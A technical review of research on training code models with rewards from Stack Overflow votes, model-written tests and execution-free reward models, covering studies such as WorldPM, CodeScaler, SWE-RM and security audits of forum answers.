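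Rosset and colleagues later tested the StackLLaMA reward model on about 17,600 pairs of answers from WebGPT, a question-answering system that searches the web. It agreed with the human choice 56.1% of the time, slightly less often than always choosing the longer answer would have (56.7%). The reward model may have done better on programming questions, which these were not, but what it learned from Stack Exchange helped little on other kinds of questions.

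Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rm-peft*, the description published with the reward model, states that the aim is to produce answers that Stack Exchange users would have rated more highly, and advises readers to check the answers against other sources. It also notes that most respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey were white or European, male and aged 25 to 34, so the votes may reflect the tastes of a fairly narrow group.

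### High accuracy on easy comparisons

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk used a much smaller model, the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo. They chose Python questions about how to use a library or interface and removed questions and answers that contained images, links or code blocks, which left 6,946 questions for training and 1,000 more recent ones for validation. They excluded code because they knew of no established way to measure the quality of generated code. Their experiment therefore covers only prose advice about programming and cannot show whether a vote-based reward leads to working programs.

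They built two reward models from the votes. The first learned to predict a value for each answer. To compute that value, they divided the answer's net votes by the number of answers to the question, clipped outliers, and scaled the results to between −1 and 1. Before clipping and scaling, 40 votes on a question with ten answers count the same as 8 votes on a question with two. The division is meant to adjust for the question's age and popularity, but it doesn't adjust for one answer being older than another. The second model learned from pairs, using the log score and comparing each answer with the highest-voted answer to the same question.

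Only 3,076 questions still had more than one answer, and they yielded 1,804 comparisons. To get more data, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk had their fine-tuned model write 6,872 more answers for questions with only one. In the pairwise data, they always labeled the generated answer as the worse one. For the other reward model, they gave the generated answers targets of around −0.5, because most were uninformative or wrong.

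The reward model that predicted numbers reached 93% accuracy in validation, counting a prediction as right if it had the correct sign. The pairwise model reached 95%. But about 79% of the comparisons were easy, because they set a person's answer against text from a very small language model. If the validation data had the same mix, a reward model that always spotted the generated text and guessed at random between two human answers would score about 90%. To reach 95%, it would need to be right on only about 76% of the human pairs.

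Comparisons with generated text can still be useful. When Askell and colleagues replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a model, their reward model transferred better to two tasks that contained generated text. A policy's answers are also generated text, so the reward model's training data should include some. But if every generated answer in that data is the worse one in its pair, the reward model doesn't learn to tell good generated answers from bad ones, which is its main task during reinforcement learning.

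The pairwise reward model was more accurate, but reinforcement learning with it did not converge, and the policy began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences. Training with the other reward model was stable. The cause of the failure is unclear. The scale of the rewards may have contributed, since the pairwise scores varied about ten times as much and the same drift penalty restrains a policy less when the rewards are larger.

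Even the stable run changed the policy's scores little. Its BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer, rose from 0.0484 after fine-tuning to 0.0489 after reinforcement learning. Its score on a similar measure based on single words fell slightly.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk also labelled generated answers to 100 questions as useful or not, and checked how near the top each scoring method ranked a useful one. On answers from the fine-tuned model, the two reward models scored 0.39 and 0.38, while simple word overlap with the forum's answer scored 0.45. Overlap has an advantage because it uses the forum's answer, which the reward models don't have. On answers from the policy after reinforcement learning, the number-predicting reward model scored 0.43 and overlap scored 0.42. The two reward models also correlated very little with each other. Both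 started from Stack Overflow votes, so how a developer converts votes into a reward can matter as much as the votes themselves.

### Judging answers from a better writer

Answers generated by a good model cause the opposite problem. Rosset and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter reward model on votes alone, using 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. It gave ChatGPT's answers low scores, even though human judges preferred them to the top-voted human answers in 57% of comparisons. On pairs of model-written answers to 500 difficult research questions, it agreed with the human judges 38.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

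A result below chance means that the reward model tended to give higher scores to the answers the judges rated lower. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to differences in style between people and language models, noise in the votes, and the absence of irrelevant answers in the training data. They then added answers to related but different questions as irrelevant examples. This roughly doubled the reward model's mean reciprocal rank for picking out the top-voted answer on Stack Exchange, from 0.31 to 0.64, but its agreement with the judges on model-written answers fell further, to 34.2%.

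Training on model-written pairs with a known winner raised agreement. In some pairs, ChatGPT answered the same question with and without relevant web pages, and in others it corrupted the facts in a good answer. With all the additions, agreement rose to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%. The questions were not about programming, and Rosset and colleagues did not go on to train a policy. But a code policy may well write in a style that no forum user would, and a reward model trained only on forum answers could misjudge it in the same way.

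### Adding acceptance and a model's opinion

Yang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to correct votes with other signals in *Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering*. Their method, ALMupQA, trains the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's model for code, on Python questions from Stack Overflow. They kept only answers with code and dropped questions with fewer than two answers, which were more than half of those they had collected. This left 270,716 questions.

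Each answer gets three scores. Writing v for its net votes, two of them are:

asker score = (v − votes for the accepted answer − mean votes) / standard deviation of votes

vote score = (v − lowest votes) / (highest votes − lowest votes)

The mean, standard deviation and extremes are all calculated over the answers to that one question. The third is a content score, for which another language model reads the question and the answer and rates how well they fit together. A weighted sum of the three ranks the answers. Training uses no separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly, so that it gives the first answer the highest probability, then the second the highest among those left, and so on down the list. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings.

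Like the vote score, the asker score defined by Yang and colleagues ranks the answers to a question purely by votes, although it is meant to capture how far the asker and the community disagree. It subtracts the votes for the accepted answer, which are the same for every answer to a question, so all the scores move by the same amount. In the running example, changing the accepted answer from the set answer to the OrderedDict answer lowers all four asker scores by 2.51 and leaves their order unchanged. As long as the weights are positive, only the content score can lift an answer above a more popular one. Acceptance does matter in an earlier stage, where Yang and colleagues fine-tune the model on accepted answers with more than 100 votes.

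Yang and colleagues address outdated answers, such as an accepted one that relies on a Python 2 interface, by finding the most similar question in their collection and adding it to the prompt with its answer. This can bring in a newer method, but because the search is based on similarity, it could just as well bring in another old one.

The reported gains depend on the measure. BLEU, here on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 11.9 for the original Code Llama to 22.9. It was 14.6 without the ranking stage, so most of the gain came from that stage. When one score was removed at a time, BLEU fell to 21.0 without the vote score, 21.6 without the content score and 22.2 without the asker score. But BLEU measures resemblance to forum answers, so training on forum answers should increase it. When GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, the average rose only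 from 7.43 to 7.54.

Yang and colleagues did not run the code in the answers, and one of their examples shows why that matters. A user asks how to force pip, Python's package installer, to reinstall the current version of a package. The original Code Llama correctly suggests the `--force-reinstall` option, and GPT-4 gives its answer 8 out of 10. GPT-4 gives ALMupQA 10 for suggesting `--upgrade`, which does not reinstall a package that is already up to date, along with `--upgrade-strategy=latest`, a setting that pip does not accept.

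## Do votes favour code that works?

A reward model trained on votes can learn to prefer working code only if working answers tend to get more votes than broken ones. The most direct test would be to run many answers to the same question and compare the results with their net votes, but most of the evidence is less direct. Several groups have audited Stack Overflow for particular faults, mainly security holes and outdated advice, and some compared the votes for faulty and sound answers. The audits found almost no connection between votes and security. Alibaba's Qwen team has trained models on votes and tested whether they can pick out the working program in a pair. The models learned something about correctness, but only the largest learned it reliably.

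### Votes on security advice

The most detailed audit covers security code in Java. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, collected 25,855 snippets that seemed to call security libraries and hand-labelled the 8,690 that closely resembled at least one other snippet. A snippet counted as insecure if it broke any rule on a list, for example by using an encryption method with known attacks, writing a secret key into the code, or accepting any certificate. A certificate is a server's proof of identity, so a program that accepts any of them may send passwords to an attacker. Of the 1,429 answers with relevant code, 644 (45%) were insecure. In every year from 2008 to 2017, at least 41% of the new answers were insecure.

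Insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for secure ones. Fischer and colleagues list this among their findings, and it looks as if voters preferred insecure code, but the difference is not statistically significant. Their test compares how answers from the two groups rank, not their averages, and it gave a p-value of 0.97. If votes had nothing to do with security, a difference at least that large would turn up 97% of the time. A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the higher average. The result is similar for most kinds of security code:

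| Kind of code | Mean score, secure | Mean score, insecure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connections | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with a shared key | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public key | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hash functions | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
| All | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

Only the comparison for random numbers, which make up about 2% of the sample, is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. With five separate comparisons, there is a 23% chance that at least one would reach that level by luck.

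The insecure answers were in threads with about twice as many views, which complicates the comparison. The audit also compared answers across different questions, whereas reward models usually learn from answers to the same question. So although it shows that a high score is not a sign of safety, it doesn't show whether a secure answer tends to score higher than an insecure one on the same page.

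Acceptance was no better a guide to security. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. The answerer's reputation helped a little. Of the 208 answers written by users with at least 20,000 points, 34% were insecure.

An earlier study of Android code found a small difference in the other direction. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, labelled 1,360 security-related snippets from answers and rated 31% as insecure, counting only code that was definitely vulnerable. Secure answers had an average score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4. Warnings in the comments didn't seem to cost an answer votes. Insecure answers with a warning averaged 15.5 and those without one averaged 6.2, probably because popular answers attract more of both votes and comments. (Both figures are above 4.4, so they must come from a different set of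 answers.)

The Android study's better-known finding is that 15.4% of 1.3 million free apps contained security-related code matching Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure snippet. These figures are weaker evidence about votes on answers than they seem. One snippet that switches off certificate checks appeared in 180,388 apps. Most of the affected apps matched code from questions, whose authors were asking for help, and only 40,786 contained code from an answer.

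Verdi, Sami and colleagues reviewed C++ code from 1,325 answers that GitHub projects link to, and found vulnerabilities in 69 of them, or about 5% (*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, 2019). That is far below the share in the Java audit, which looked only at security code. The 1,325 answers had an average score above 82, so even very popular answers can contain vulnerabilities, but the study doesn't compare the scores of vulnerable and safe answers. Verdi and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and others in which about 31% of snippets may have contained API misuse (incorrect calls to a library's functions) that could cause crashes or leak resources such as memory.

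Most insecure code works in the everyday sense. According to Fischer and colleagues' Java audit, many people voted for the snippet that accepts any certificate mainly because it is simple and makes connection errors go away. The snippet would also pass a unit test that opens a connection and checks the reply, so a reward based on ordinary tests would miss the flaw too. The audit found 32 near-identical copies of this code in answers, and askers had accepted 13 of them (41%). One of the 32 answers included a warning against using the code in a real product, and six had a comment about the danger. The largest group of secure snippets, 65 copies of code for logging in to Facebook, mostly failed to solve the asker's problem, and askers had accepted 18 of them (28%). Two groups are weak evidence, but we would expect this difference if people accept whatever gets rid of the error.

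### Outdated answers

Code can also stop working after people have voted for it. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched comments for words such as "deprecated" or "obsolete" and found 52,177 answers that readers seemed to have flagged as outdated. They checked a random sample of 669 against documentation and other evidence, and about three-quarters were outdated.

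In 58.4% of cases, the comment flagging an answer as outdated appeared within a day of the answer, which suggests that the advice was already out of date when its author posted it. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the flagged answers. Zhang and colleagues also studied 669 answers that they had confirmed as outdated. Users later updated 20.5% of them and posted a newer answer in 6.3% of cases. In the whole dataset, the researchers found no asker who had moved the acceptance mark to another answer after the comment.

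About 64% of the confirmed cases were legacy answers, which still work or still suit people on older versions, like the OrderedDict answer in the running example. The rest no longer worked. The method flagged few answers, 0.36% even for Node.js, the worst-affected topic, but it finds only problems that somebody noticed and described in certain words. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether outdated answers lose votes, but votes cast before an answer became outdated still count.

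### Why voters miss errors

The simplest reason is that many voters probably never run the code, and often they couldn't run it as posted. Many snippets are fragments of a larger program, and some have "(...)" in place of missing lines. For their Android study, Fischer and colleagues used a tool designed to analyse incomplete Java programs, but it could process only 85% of the answer snippets and 67% of the question snippets. Most of the rest had too many syntax errors.

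Running the code once may not reveal the fault either. One of the vulnerable C++ answers builds a random string by picking characters from a list of 62 letters and digits. C++ stores an end marker after the last character, and the code counts it as a 63rd choice. Each pick has a 1 in 63 chance of inserting an end marker, which can cut the string short. A ten-character string has about a 15% chance of containing at least one, so most people who try the code once will see a correct result.

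Experts can miss such faults too, and a reader skimming for a quick fix is unlikely to do better. The three reviewers in Verdi and colleagues' study had all passed a graduate course in secure C++ programming, but their agreement on which snippets were vulnerable was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences through group discussion and majority votes, and the whole process took 868 hours.

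When people do find a problem, they may never report it on the site. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto (2017), in *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code*, surveyed 89 people who had used Stack Overflow for programming. Two-thirds had run into problems after reusing code from the site, and 56% never reported them on the post. The sample came mostly from Facebook and a Thai technology site, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. For most of the site's history, users also needed a minimum reputation to downvote, so even more failures went unrecorded. Someone who copied a broken snippet and gave up usually had no effect on its score.

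Answerers don't always fix their code when told it is outdated. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues also surveyed 201 high-reputation answerers, and more than half had been told that code in their answers was outdated. About a fifth of those rarely or never fixed it.

Standards also change. The Java audit found 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, but most used methods that researchers didn't show to be broken until 2011 or 2012, so voting for those answers was reasonable at the time. Vote totals alone don't distinguish these votes from votes by people who should have known better.

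Acceptance has a different weakness: it resembles a unit test with only one case, which is one person's machine, library version and input. The asker is more likely than other readers to have tried the code, and Zhang and colleagues found that askers who flagged an outdated answer were especially likely to report an error from running it. But an asker might well accept the set answer from the running example if it happened to work on their list.

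### How well people judge code when they try

Votes might be a poor guide because voters are careless or because judging code is hard. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, give some idea of how hard it is. They had 18 software developers judge pairs of programs in which one was known to be better, with three developers per pair. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other failed a demanding set of tests. In another 352, one was faster, and in 207, one was more secure according to an automatic analyser. They removed the comments from all the programs, partly because comments written by a language model can make faulty code sound right.

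The developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, or 23.4 minutes on all three. Their majority verdict still failed to identify the better program in 15.1% to 40.3% of pairs, depending on the property. They did best on correctness. None of the developers rated their confidence as low for any of the three properties, so their confidence did not indicate how accurate they were.

The correctness result is probably close to the best to expect from a few people looking at short programs. Some of the developers also mentioned testing the code by hand, so the result doesn't measure reading alone. Adding voters improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a majority of three that is right 85% of the time would imply that each person is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of a few dozen such people would almost never be wrong. But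 real voters tend to overlook the same subtle bug, and on a forum they can see the current score and read a persuasive explanation beside the code.

### What models learn from 15 million votes

A reward model trains on far more answers than any voter reads, so it could in principle learn patterns that individual votes show only faintly. The largest test of this idea is *WorldPM*, in which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange. Each pair contained two answers to the same question whose net votes differed by any amount, with acceptance counted as one extra upvote. They had also tried Reddit and Quora, but a model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs beat models trained on the same number of pairs from either site on every benchmark they used.

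Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Each model saw every training pair only once. To test whether the models had learned anything about correctness, the researchers gave them pairs with a known right answer. The first coding set, MBPP-Plus, contains pairs of programs that language models wrote for short exercises. One program in each pair passes its tests and the other fails. The second set, the coding part of the RM-Bench benchmark, also pairs correct programs with incorrect ones.

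They measured the loss, which is the average Bradley-Terry penalty, so lower is better. The three models had the same votes to learn from but behaved very differently:

- The 1.5-billion model did not improve on either coding set, or on any of the other sets with known answers.
- The 7-billion model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus as it saw more votes, but got worse on the RM-Bench programs.
- The 72-billion model improved steadily on both, and also on mathematics, factual questions and following instructions.

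This is probably because votes reward several things at once, and a model can learn only from those it can detect. Any model can detect that an answer is long or contains a code block, but to learn that working programs win slightly more often, it must be able to tell, at least some of the time, whether a program works. A large model gets much of that ability from pretraining. The experiment covered only three sizes, all from one family of models released in 2024, so votes may start to help with code at a smaller size in newer models.

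Wang and colleagues then turned each vote-trained model into an ordinary reward model by fine-tuning it on a conventional preference dataset. They compared it with a model that had the same fine-tuning but no training on the votes. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the 72-billion-parameter model scored the working program higher, after an adjustment for length and formatting.

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP-Plus, no votes | MBPP-Plus, with votes | RM-Bench code, no votes | RM-Bench code, with votes |
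|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 70.50 | 78.76 | 60.75 | 69.30 |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 75.02 | 79.46 | 67.32 | 70.18 |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 82.28 | 82.39 | 72.15 | 73.46 |

The votes added more than 8 points on each set when combined with 7,000 pairs of other data, but only 0.1 and 1.3 points when combined with 800,000. Votes therefore seem mainly to substitute for other preference data, and to be most useful to a developer who has little of it. The 7-billion-parameter model also gained in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.8 points, even though votes alone had made it worse on the RM-Bench programs.

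These accuracies are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but running the tests would score 100% on MBPP-Plus, because its labels came from those tests. Even the best model in the table ranks the broken program higher in about 18% of MBPP-Plus pairs and 27% of RM-Bench pairs. In reinforcement learning, each of those mistakes would push the policy towards the broken program.

The team then used GRPO to train a policy from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same company, with two reward models that differed only in whether they had first been trained on the votes. The policy scored 56.6 on an internal coding benchmark with the ordinary reward model and 64.5 with the vote-trained one, the largest difference on any of the team's internal benchmarks. However, these benchmarks use a language model to compare answers, so the result shows that the model rated the code higher, and the code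 may or may not have passed more tests.

Wang and colleagues don't propose replacing execution with votes. They note that mathematics and coding already have highly accurate automatic rewards, and they see reward models as mainly useful in areas where nobody can write down a rule. Their own results fit this view poorly, because more votes kept improving the 72-billion-parameter model on questions with checkable answers, while its agreement with people's general preferences stopped improving early or got worse.

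### Length as a shortcut

A model could do well on coding pairs without understanding code if working programs tended to be longer or shorter than broken ones. Wang and colleagues found this problem in MBPP-Plus. Among the programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, one of the four models that supplied the pairs, the correct one was usually shorter, with a correlation of −0.62 between length and correctness, so they removed that model's programs. For the other three models, the correlation was between −0.13 and +0.05, too weak for length to help much.

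They also adjusted the reported accuracies. For each set of pairs, they combined the reward model's score with differences in length, headings, lists and bold text, using the weights that best predicted the right answers. This gives every model the full benefit of style, so the remaining differences between models should reflect content. The adjustment makes little difference to the main result. Without it, the votes still raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 from 70.2% to 77.5% on MBPP-Plus and from 61.2% to 69.3% on the RM-Bench programs.

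Stack Exchange voters somewhat favour longer answers, and early in training the models exaggerated this preference. Very early on, one model predicted the vote correctly in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. As it trained on more data, the first figure stayed about the same and the second kept rising. Larger models also relied less on length. This may partly explain why earlier vote-based reward models, which had far fewer parameters and were trained on far fewer pairs, learned such shallow cues.

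In one of the paper's examples, a vote-trained model judged code better than a person did. A user asked for a concise browser script that copies the text of the link under the mouse pointer. The human judge chose the shorter of two scripts, which can't work because it looks for the link under a name that doesn't exist. The model scored that script −0.66 and the working one 1.42. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores correspond to an 89% chance that people would prefer the working script. The researchers picked the example, so it shows only that this can happen.

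### How noisy votes can still carry a signal

Suppose a working answer has more votes than a broken one in 55% of pairs. Any single pair is then very weak evidence. But among 1,000 such pairs, the working answer would have more votes in about 550. If votes were unrelated to whether the code works, that number would be about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a difference of 50 would rarely arise by chance. A dataset with millions of pairs can reveal much weaker tendencies.

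The Bradley-Terry formula turns the tendency into a score. If p is the share of pairs that the working answer wins, and the model can see nothing else that predicts the winner, the penalty is smallest when

score of working answer − score of broken answer = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The gap is 0.20 for p = 0.55 and 2.20 for p = 0.9. Random errors in the votes shrink the gap without reversing it. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so a gap of 0.20 would produce the same advantages as one of 2.20 if a group of attempts differed only in whether the code worked. In practice, attempts also differ in length, layout and explanation. If those differences change the reward model's score by more than 0.20, they will affect the advantages more than correctness does.

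In a smaller experiment with the 7-billion model, Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in votes and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on leads of 11 votes or more averaged 60.5% across five sets of questions with checkable answers, including MBPP-Plus, while the model trained on leads of one or two votes averaged 59.4%. On RM-Bench as a whole, the model trained on narrow leads did better, by 75.2% to 71.1%. A bigger lead often just means that the page had more visitors, so it adds little information about which answer is right. These results count against discarding pairs with narrow leads, which the logarithmic vote score does when the answers are popular.

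The second experiment compared subject areas. A model trained only on Stack Overflow votes averaged 63.0% on the five checkable sets, and a model trained only on votes from the mathematics site averaged 62.0%. If the models were learning facts about particular libraries or languages from votes, the difference would probably be larger, at least on code, though the average could hide this. They may instead be learning general signs of a careful answer, such as addressing the case the question asks about.

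Filtering out noisy votes improved accuracy modestly. Wang and colleagues used strong existing reward models to remove pairs in which the lower-voted answer got the higher score. On the checkable sets, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 65.1% with either of two filters, and to 65.5% with both. The filter models scored 70.5% and 72.8%, so training on the filtered pairs did not transfer all of their ability.

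They also trained models only on pairs that a filter had rejected, and these models were right about 35% of the time, well below chance. Wang and colleagues regard the rejected votes as genuine preferences that a model should learn to reconcile with the others. The experiment can't show whether they are right or the votes were simply wrong. The vote in every rejected pair disagrees with the filter by definition, so a model trained on those pairs learns to reverse the filter's judgement, and since the filter is usually right, the model is usually wrong. That would happen even if the votes in those pairs were random.

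More data helps only when voters' errors point in different directions and so cancel out. If voters favoured the code that accepts any certificate over a secure alternative in 60% of pairs, the formula would score the insecure code 0.41 higher, and another million pairs would only make that estimate more precise. The coding sets that Wang and colleagues used would not reveal the mistake, because they test whether a short program gives the right results, not whether it is safe to use.

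## What can be rewarded when there are no tests to run?

Tests can check only code that runs, and much of the code on Stack Overflow doesn't run as posted. Hossain, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2019), in *Executability of Python Snippets in Stack Overflow*, tried to run Python snippets on a large scale and succeeded with 27.92% of them after minor adjustments. Whether a snippet ran made no significant difference to whether the asker accepted the answer. This is further evidence that accepted answers don't always contain working code, but it also suggests that many askers want to see how something is done and can supply the rest themselves. A reward that gave 0 to every snippet that didn't run would reject about 72% of these snippets, probably including many from good answers.

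### Which answers lack tests, and why

Some code fails only because its environment lacks something it needs. *Gistable* (2018) reports that most Python gists, short files that developers share on GitHub, did not run in a default Python environment, mainly because it lacked the right packages or settings. A simple program that guessed the missing packages got some of the failing gists to run, but not most. Code like this can be tested once someone supplies the packages.

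Compiled languages such as C# and Java add an obstacle because the compiler requires a complete unit of code with every name defined. *From Query to Usable Code* (2016) examined Stack Overflow snippets in C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. The C# snippets were often missing semicolons, which a repair program can add. Undefined names are harder to fix because whoever writes a test must also write the missing classes and guess how they behaved.

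Other questions can't be checked with a test. "Why does a set lose the order of a list?" needs an explanation, and no program's output can show whether the explanation is right. A web page can load without errors and still have text overlapping its pictures. Large projects may have tests, but some check something other than what the task describes. Each attempt also needs a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, so running thousands of attempts can cost too much.

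| Kind of answer | Could somebody write tests? | Are there forum votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment with missing packages or settings | Yes, after rebuilding the environment | Many |
| Fragment of a C# or Java program | Yes, after writing the missing parts | Many |
| Explanation of a concept | No | Many |
| Web page or other interface | For its behaviour, but hardly for its looks | For snippets, rarely for whole pages |
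| Change to a large project | Yes, at a high cost | Hardly any |

### Tests written by a model

If the code can run but has no tests, a language model can write them, as in AceCoder, but the same misunderstanding can then affect both the code and its test. Suppose a model overlooks the requirement to keep the list's order. It writes the set answer, then makes the same mistake when working out the expected result for `[2, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1]` and records `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. The set answer now passes and the three correct answers fail. GRPO would give the set answer an advantage of +1.73 and each correct answer −0.58, the exact reverse of the advantages from the correct test.

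Generating more tests helps if their mistakes differ. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model write 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval Plus, a set of Python exercises with thorough tests. A second model wrote 100 tests per problem without seeing the benchmark's own. The researchers kept the program that passed the most generated tests, then checked it against the benchmark's tests. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, using more of them raised the share of problems solved by 11 percentage points for programs by Llama3-8B and by 5 points for programs by the larger Llama3-70B. Harder problems gained the most, as long as at least one of the programs was correct.

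Ma and colleagues also trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests. Its training data contained only tests that a known correct solution passed and that caught wrong solutions from a weaker model. The errors it made on HumanEval Plus show what pooling can and can't fix:

| | One test | 100 tests pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 11.2% | 16.5% |
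| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 80.5% |

Pooling tests accepted many correct programs that a single bad test would have rejected, but it also accepted more wrong ones, probably because many of the tests miss the same bugs. Adding more tests doesn't help if they all miss the same bugs. Variety seems to matter more than the quality of each test. Llama3.1-70B wrote better individual tests than CodeRM-8B, but its pooled tests were slightly less accurate.

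For training, accepting wrong programs is the bigger worry, because a policy will produce more of whatever is accepted. Ma and colleagues found a hint of this even without training. In one setup, results got worse as the pool of candidate programs grew, which they attributed to wrong programs that happen to pass the tests.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, give an idea of how much test quality matters in reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on three collections of problems, with test results as the reward. With 24,000 problems whose tests had been carefully verified, the model averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks. With two collections that relied on generated tests, it averaged 33.5% and 35.4%. The problems also differed, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

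### Reward models that read the code

An execution-free reward model scores a program by reading its code, so scoring needs neither tests nor a sandbox. CodeScaler still used test results for training. Zhu and colleagues first trained a policy on the 24,000 verified problems with an ordinary test-based reward and kept the programs it wrote during training. They labeled a program good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any. They then paired good programs with bad ones, added some programs written for other problems as further bad examples, and trained the reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

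Zhu and colleagues also tried a looser rule, similar to AceCoder's, that counted a program as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests. Under this rule, the trained policy's average fell from 38.56% to 37.94%.

They also added two safeguards against outputs like StackLLaMA's empty code blocks. An answer must contain exactly one code block, and the code in it must parse. Otherwise the reward is 0. For valid code with a raw score of z, the reward is

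reward = ln(1 + e^z)

which is always positive. A raw score of −2 becomes 0.13, for example, so even code that the reward model dislikes beats code that doesn't parse. The next table compares policies trained on the same 24,000 problems with different rewards, by their average success rate on the four benchmarks.

| Reward | 8-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
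| Test results | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |
| AceCoder's reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |

CodeScaler, a model trained to predict test results, made a better reward than the tests themselves, even though it isn't very accurate. On pairs of programs from the training run, it scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues credit its finer scale, which can still favour the attempt that looks closest to correct when every attempt fails its tests. CodeScaler also had an advantage because it had learned from labelled solutions to the problems used in that run. On the two collections with generated tests, its lead for the 14-billion-parameter model was about 2 points instead of 4.

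The experiment most relevant to missing tests added 20,000 generated problems without tests to the training set. The paper reports a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained model, but most of that came from the original problems. Adding the generated problems raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 38.56% with the original problems alone to 39.60%, a useful but small gain. The new problems were self-contained exercises like the old ones, so the experiment doesn't show how CodeScaler would score a fragment with half its context missing.

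### A good judge of the best attempt can be a bad reward

Judging code by reading it is more attractive for large projects, where running the tests takes a lot of computing. SWE-RM (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), a model from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reads the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a bug, along with the final change to the code. It then predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the fix works, and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Its developers trained it on about 100,000 attempts, labelled by whether they passed the project's tests.

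Researchers had two coding models each make 32 attempts at every bug in SWE-bench Verified, then used the reward model SWE-RM to choose one attempt per bug. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%, which were strong results for open models in 2025. Much of the benefit depended on SWE-RM's ability to process long records of the attempts. In a separate test, a version limited to 32,000 tokens could assign scores to only 12.5% of the attempts.

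More surprisingly, two early versions of the reward model, A and B, raised success rates by almost the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points) when used to choose among attempts, but had very different effects when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. A produced steady improvement, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

An invented group of four attempts shows how this can happen. Both models give their highest score to a correct attempt, so both would pick a correct one. The advantages are those GRPO would calculate from the scores.

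| Attempt | Score from A | Advantage | Score from B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.18 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −1.57 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.7 | +0.39 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.6 | 0.00 |

Choosing an attempt uses only the top score, but training uses all the scores. Training on model B's scores would push the policy hard away from one of the two correct attempts and towards a wrong one. The usual measure of how well a model ranks attempts is AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct attempt above a random wrong one. In the example, AUC is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, which is no better than chance. The real models' AUC differed by 0.095.

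Shum and colleagues also blame poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct. A's calibration error was about a third of B's. GRPO would cancel an error that shifted every score in a group by the same amount, but not one that varied from attempt to attempt. Since B was worse on both measures and had different training data, the comparison doesn't show which flaw caused the collapse.

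A policy trained with a well-calibrated SWE-RM as its only reward did about as well as one trained on test results. On a multilingual set of bugs, the first solved 33.0% and the second 33.3%, while a policy trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 21.0%. Adding SWE-RM's score to the test reward worked best. The policy trained on both solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the one trained on tests alone.

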